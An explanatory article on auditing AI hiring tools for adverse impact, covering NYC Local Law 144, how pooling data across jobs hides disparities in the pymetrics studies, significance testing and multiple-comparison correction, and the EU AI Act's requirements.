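New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit must also state how many applicants it left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a low one.

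The rules let an auditor combine records from several employers and from different types of jobs. Gerchick and colleagues point out that an employer could therefore rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's worked example appears to pool all the data without distinguishing between positions or employers.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the 116 published audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But they often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because they drew on the same underlying analyses. Pooled data would explain the identical results, but the researchers couldn't establish the reason.

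The breakdowns by sex alone, mentioned earlier, showed no ratio below 0.8, but they pooled jobs. They are therefore weak evidence about any particular job, because gaps favoring men in some jobs may have canceled out gaps favoring women in others.

Pooling causes a further problem for tools that score applicants, because the city's rules count how many women and men score above the median of the whole sample. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants for an analyst's job, all above 60, and 1,000 for a receptionist's job, all below 60. Whether someone is above the median then depends only on which job they applied for. If 400 of the analyst applicants and 600 of the receptionist applicants are women, 40% of the women and 60% of the men are above the median, and the women's ratio is 0.67. The ratio would be the same if the tool scored every woman who applied for the analyst's job above every man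 who applied for it, or below every one of them.

An auditor could fix this by using each job's own median. Using the employer's actual cutoff would be even better, since few employers interview exactly half of their applicants.

### The pymetrics studies

The tools of one vendor, pymetrics, allow a direct test of what pooling hides. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scores applicants by how closely their play resembles the employees'.

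*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined pymetrics' source code and data to check whether the company released only models with impact ratios of at least 0.8. The audit found that the software enforced this rule, with reasonable safeguards against mistakes and manipulation. Four of the eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the university team wrote that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results.

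Later, researchers at pymetrics published selection rates for real applicants, pooled across all positions. They too found no gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule.

Bommasani and colleagues then obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could not veto the research. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers typically rejected the rest.

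The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested only positions for which enough applicants had stated their race or gender. The counts in the table are adjusted for the number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 55.1% | 55.7% |
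| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Average ratio across positions | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 17 (1.8%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Share of group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

The study's main findings concern race. White applicants had the highest pooled selection rate, 58.3%, and the rate for Black applicants was not far below it, with a ratio of 0.90. Yet a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded.

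Grouping the positions by broad occupation would also have hidden most of this. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact against them. An auditor who holds occupation constant can therefore still miss gaps in individual jobs.

However, the drop from 0.90 to an average of 0.84 probably overstates how much disparity pooling hid. In each position, the researchers compared every group with the one that had the highest selection rate, which in a small pool may just have been lucky. Even White applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, had an average ratio of only 0.96. The number of positions with significant gaps is better evidence of how much pooling hid.

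### What the pymetrics data show about gender

For women, the pooled and separate analyses largely agree. Only 17 positions, which received 4,825 applications from women, had adverse impact against women. The sex with the higher selection rate in a position always has a ratio of exactly 1, so average ratios below 1 for both sexes mean that women did better in some positions and men in others. But most of these gaps were too small or uncertain to count as adverse impact.

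This result is reassuring only for the applicants whose gender is known, and gender is missing for 52% of the sample. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for demographic information, so gender may be missing for everyone who applied to some positions. If the employers that didn't allow the question also used models that treated women worse, this result would not show it.

The results are less reassuring when gender and race are combined. Each group was compared with the most successful combination of race and gender in each position. Black women faced adverse impact in 56 positions, which received 44% of Black women's applications. Black men faced it in 71 positions, which received 35% of Black men's applications. A Black woman was therefore quite likely to apply for a position with adverse impact against Black women, but hardly ever for one with adverse impact against women as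 a whole.

The study can't show whether any of these gaps were justified, because the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They also treated every score below 0.5 as a rejection, but some clients sorted applicants into several tiers.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

The 2021 audit and the 2026 study tested the models on different people, so their findings don't contradict each other. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group of typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each protected group. Wilson and colleagues checked that procedure, not real applicants' results. People who apply for a particular job may play the games differently from the reference group.

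Raghavan and Kim point out that a model passes or fails a test of selection rates only on a particular set of people. A model with equal rates in New York may have unequal ones in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A vendor could also improve its results without changing the model, by adding well-qualified women to the test data. Raghavan and Kim conclude that passing an audit shouldn't protect a company from later claims of discrimination.

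Selection rates also don't measure the quality of the selections. A tool that picks applicants at random will tend to pass, though it is useless to the employer. The four-fifths rule is also stricter for selective jobs. If an employer hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which fails. If another hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81, which passes, even though the employer rejects Black applicants at 2.7 times the rate of White applicants. A job-by-job audit will therefore tend to flag an employer's most selective jobs.

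Raghavan and Kim still want auditors to calculate selection rates. Unlike measures of accuracy, selection rates don't depend on past performance reviews, which may themselves be biased. But before a tool is released, its developer has data on how past employees turned out, so they propose three further checks:

- how accurately the tool predicts the outcome it was built to predict
- whether it is equally accurate for women and men
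- whether women and men with the same score go on to do equally well

The third check resembles the earlier comparison of candidates with equal expected performance, and it has the same weakness when the performance data are biased.

### Small samples and many tests

The main drawback of computing selection rates for each job is that each job has fewer applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first firm has 100 applicants of each sex, and the second has 10 of each. If the second firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would indicate adverse impact against men instead.

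To check whether chance could explain such a gap, an auditor can calculate

z = (men's rate − women's rate) / √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/w))

where p is the selection rate for everyone together, and m and w are the numbers of men and women. By convention, a z of at least 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant. The first firm's z is 0.10 / 0.061 = 1.63, and the second firm's is 0.52. So even with 200 applicants, a ratio of 0.67 can fall short of significance.

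An employer that selects 50% of men and 40% of women would need about 190 applicants of each sex for the gap to be statistically significant. If it selected 5% of men and 4% of women, the ratio of the rates would still be 0.8, but it would need about 3,300 applicants of each sex. Positions in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average, but few small employers come close to that. An audit of a small employer's individual jobs may therefore find no significant gap even if its tool is badly biased.

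Ignoring statistical significance would be no better. Suppose a fair tool recommends half of all applicants, and each job has 50 female and 50 male applicants. In about a quarter of the jobs, one sex's selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's by chance alone.

Pooling has the opposite problem, because almost any gap is statistically significant with enough data. In the pymetrics data, the pooled selection rates for men and women differ by only 0.6 percentage points. By a rough calculation, this gap has a z-score of about 8, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.99, which is little cause for concern. An auditor should therefore consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, as courts generally do.

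Sample size also affects which jobs an audit flags, because a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. This may be one reason the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants were 11% of those tested but received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

The other cost is that testing hundreds of jobs produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 of 772 positions, or 17.6%, before correcting for this. To correct it, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the results flagged. It works on p-values, each of which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool treated the groups alike:

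1. List the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, which is 0.05 multiplied by its place in the list and divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and flag that job and every job above it in the list.

Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the first two jobs. Without the correction, the auditor would flag four.

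The correction reduced the 136 positions to 82. Some of the other 54 were probably false alarms, but others may have had real gaps that the data could not confirm. The corrected count is better for judging a vendor's tools as a whole. But an applicant who sues over the one job she applied for hasn't searched hundreds of others for a gap, so the uncorrected result for that job may be more relevant. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about an agency that chooses particular employers to investigate.

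Averaging the gaps within jobs, as in the Berkeley example, uses all the data without pooling the applicants. But gaps that favor women in some jobs still offset gaps that favor men in others, so an auditor also needs to check how much the gaps vary from job to job.

### What job-by-job ratios miss

Computing selection-rate ratios separately for each job suits pymetrics, because people chose where to apply before they played its games. But these ratios can't show whether a system steers women toward worse-paid vacancies, as in the earlier warehouse example.

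Selection-rate ratios for separate jobs also can't show whether the same people are rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of the applicants who had applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected by chance. Part of the reason may be that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a woman whose style of play scores poorly could be rejected by one employer after another. This could happen even if women and men had equal selection rates in every job. To find such people, an auditor has to link each applicant's results across employers, which usually only the vendor can do.

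### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The requirements for these systems were due to apply to vendors and employers from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

Vendors will have to examine the data used to train and test a system for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The data must also take account of the setting in which the system will be used. This is a reason to test a tool on people who apply for the kind of job it will screen, since a general reference group may differ from them. But these requirements don't name any comparison between women and men, and the Act doesn't prescribe selection rates, set a threshold like four-fifths or specify whether to pool jobs. A vendor could examine its data with every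 job merged, and an employer that wanted figures for its own vacancies would have to ask for them.
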